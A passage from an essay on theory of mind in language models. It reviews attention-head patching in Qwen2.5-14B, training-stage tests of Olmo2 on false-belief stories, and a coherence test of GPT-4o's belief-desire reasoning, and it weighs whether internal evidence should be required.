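The researchers took the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B one at a time and replaced each head's output on one prompt with its output on a matched prompt. The largest effects came from heads in layers 29 to 35 when the two prompts differed in whether Alice's belief was out of date, and from heads in later layers when they differed in the answer. Largely the same heads mattered for outdated beliefs, outdated photographs and copied lists. Across all the heads, the effects for beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with those for photographs and 0.87 with those for code.

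They then steered 22 of these heads using directions calculated from each kind of problem. On the belief stories, the direction from photographs shifted the log-odds towards the other answer by 23.2, compared with 20.9 for the direction from beliefs and 15.6 for the one from code. The directions from beliefs and photographs transferred less well to code, where they had less than 40% of the effect of the direction from code.

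These results suggest that the heads carry a signal that a belief, photograph or list is out of date. They also count against the idea that the model merely recalls the usual plot of false belief stories, since a program that copies a list doesn't follow that plot. But a shift in the log-odds does not always change the model's answer. In a separate experiment, the model named the old location 31% of the time when the researchers added a "false belief" signal to true belief stories. When they subtracted the signal from false belief stories, it named the new location only 5% of the time.

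This mechanism isn't specific to beliefs, but on the minimal definition that doesn't count against the model. It would matter to someone who thinks belief attribution has to be a separate ability. In the same way, people really do remember other people's birthdays, even though they use the same memory for shopping lists.

More seriously, the signal may not be tied to any particular person. Each question concerned one character after one change, so Sahin and colleagues could not test whether the model keeps Alice's outdated belief separate from Bob's accurate one. They also did not test a character who sees an object moved and later hears, falsely, that it is back in its old place. They conclude that their results do not establish whether the models also represent other minds.

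### Watching the behaviour emerge during training

Another study suggests that models can confuse one character's belief with another's. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Pamela Rivière, Cameron Jones and Sean Trott tested saved copies of models from different points in their training. They used the same 192 passages as before and added questions about plain facts, such as where an object was at the end of the story. They reasoned that a model that really works out beliefs should first be able to keep track of what happened.

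Only large models with a great deal of training did better than chance on the belief questions. The two larger Olmo2 models improved late in the first stage of training, after processing far more language than a person encounters in a lifetime. The smallest Olmo2 model stayed at chance. So did Pythia models of every size, which had about a tenth as much training text as the Olmo2 models or less.

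The 13-billion-parameter version of Olmo2, one of the best of the 41 models that Trott and colleagues tested in 2026, learned where objects were before it learned where characters would look for them, as one would hope. But it still got some of the facts wrong. In one passage, David puts some wine in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge. In such passages, the model usually identified who had moved the object to its final place, but when asked who had put it in its first place, it kept favouring the character who moved it later.

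The model's answers about Marta's beliefs were worse. Marta always knows where the wine is, because she moved it. Yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model favoured the garage, and more strongly when David's belief was false. A signal that marked somebody's belief as out of date without identifying whose would produce this kind of error. This is only a guess about the cause, since Sahin and colleagues studied different models.

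Part of the late improvement may also have come from the model simply favouring the old location more. That would explain why, around the time the model got better at false belief passages without the word "thinks", it suddenly got worse at true belief passages with it. Later stages of training improved the model's answers about false beliefs but did not remove the influence of "thinks".

### Testing for one consistent theory

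Outsiders can't use these methods on models whose parameters are secret, but they can still test whether a model's answers fit together. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) treat a theory of mind as a theory of how mental states cause actions. On this view, the theory need not be the one people have, but it should be *coherent* (beliefs, desires and costs combine in a systematic way), *abstract* (the same principles apply in different settings) and *consistent* (predictions of actions agree with explanations of them).

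The researchers invented a small world in which Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes both fruits or only one. They gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of his beliefs, his desires and the actual contents, and asked which container he would open. Since Jason can't see inside, the actual contents should make no difference to his choice.

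GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a set of rules that took account of beliefs, desires and the effort of walking than with simpler rules that left out one or more of these. This is some evidence of coherence, although the test was easy in one respect, because the right answer under the full rules is "box" 85% of the time.

To test abstractness, the researchers moved the problem to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture, and the character has beliefs about which type each one is. Every combination corresponds to one in Jason's room. The full rules again matched GPT-4o best, but less closely, and GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated only moderately (r = 0.48). When it had to infer mental states from actions, the correlation between settings was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires, and 0.39 for both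 together.

The consistency test compares predictions with explanations. If GPT-4o predicts that Jason would cross the room only when he believes the box has nothing he likes, then on learning that he crossed the room, it should infer that he believed this. In symbols:

P(belief | action, desire) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief)

The researchers calculated the right-hand side from GPT-4o's predictions and compared it with the beliefs GPT-4o inferred when asked directly, then did the same for desires. They also tried a more lenient test, which required only that the mental state GPT-4o inferred would lead it to predict the action it was explaining. GPT-4o's answers fell short of the near-perfect agreement the researchers expected on both tests, in both worlds.

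Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions are unrelated to its inferences, and that its social skill does not come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind. But predictions and inferences can be related without agreeing perfectly. The study also reports no human participants on the same problems, so it is unclear how closely people's predictions and inferences would agree. Requiring near-perfect agreement from a model without measuring it in people does not meet the parity condition.

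The two worlds may not be as equivalent as the researchers assume. Someone who dislikes oranges can take only an apple from a box that holds both, but someone who dislikes action can't watch only the romance in an action romance. A sensible person might therefore wait 85 minutes for a pure romance, yet see no reason to cross a room for a basket that holds only apples. Mixtures could reasonably change the choice in this way in 36 of the 243 combinations, the same number in which the full rules favour the basket. GPT-4o's predictions should therefore differ somewhat between the worlds, but this would hardly explain a correlation as low as 0.18 for desires.

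For belief attribution, the results are less damaging than the paper's title suggests. Inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well from one world to the other, and most of the problems involved desires. But a subject has to connect beliefs with actions to use them, and that connection was weak in the consistency test.

The researchers tested only one version of GPT-4o, from May 2024, and took its answers from its next-word probabilities, so it could not reason before answering. They expect other language models to perform similarly, but leave open whether future ones could develop a theory of mind. The test will remain useful after this result is out of date, since anyone can give it to a newer model or to people.

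### Can researchers require evidence from inside?

We credit children with belief attribution without looking at their brains, so requiring researchers to look inside a model first may seem unfair. A defender of the requirement can reply that we lack the background evidence for models that, as Millière and Buckner pointed out, helps us interpret people's scores, and that studies of models can supply something comparable.

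| Background evidence about people | Closest evidence about models so far |
|---|---|
| The ability emerges early | In Olmo2, success came late and took far more language than a person ever encounters |
| It is specific to agents | In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same heads deal with outdated beliefs, photographs and lists |
| It can vary independently of general intelligence | Damage that lowered scores on belief stories also impaired copying and, in most models, general knowledge |

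None of these findings gives a model's score the support that a child's score has. But they come from different open models and don't explain how GPT-5 outperformed people at producing false beliefs.

One objection to requiring a specialised mechanism is that it holds models to a standard that people never had to meet. Brain imaging does suggest that people have specialised machinery. A region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to stories about false beliefs than to the same content in outdated photographs, though Sahin and colleagues note that some researchers have questioned this. But people credited one another with beliefs about beliefs long before brain imaging existed. If imaging had shown that the brain handles beliefs and photographs in the same way, psychologists would have revised their theories of how people attribute beliefs, but they would not have doubted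 that people do so.

It seems best to treat internal evidence as useful but not required. In the earlier example, success in three unfamiliar formats raised the probability that a model tracks beliefs from 20% to about 46%. If researchers then found an internal state that is five times as likely to be present in a model that tracks beliefs as in one that doesn't, the probability would rise to about 81%. Success in four more unfamiliar formats would have almost the same effect, so a model could in principle earn the same confidence through behaviour alone. Requiring inspection would also mean that nobody outside a company could justifiably ascribe the ability to a model whose parameters the company kept secret, however well the model did.

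Studies of a model's internal states also need varied stories. If every story in an experiment can be solved by checking who saw the object being moved, the internal state that researchers find may represent only who saw the move, rather than what each character believes.

Internal evidence can also give us reason to discount a good score, and using it this way raises little problem of parity between models and humans. Suppose researchers found that a model's answers about Sean depended on a signal that appeared whenever anyone left a room, regardless of what that person knew. They should then stop counting those answers as evidence of belief attribution. We would likewise discount a student's answers if we learned that the student had copied them from a neighbour, and we would not need to examine the student's brain to do so.
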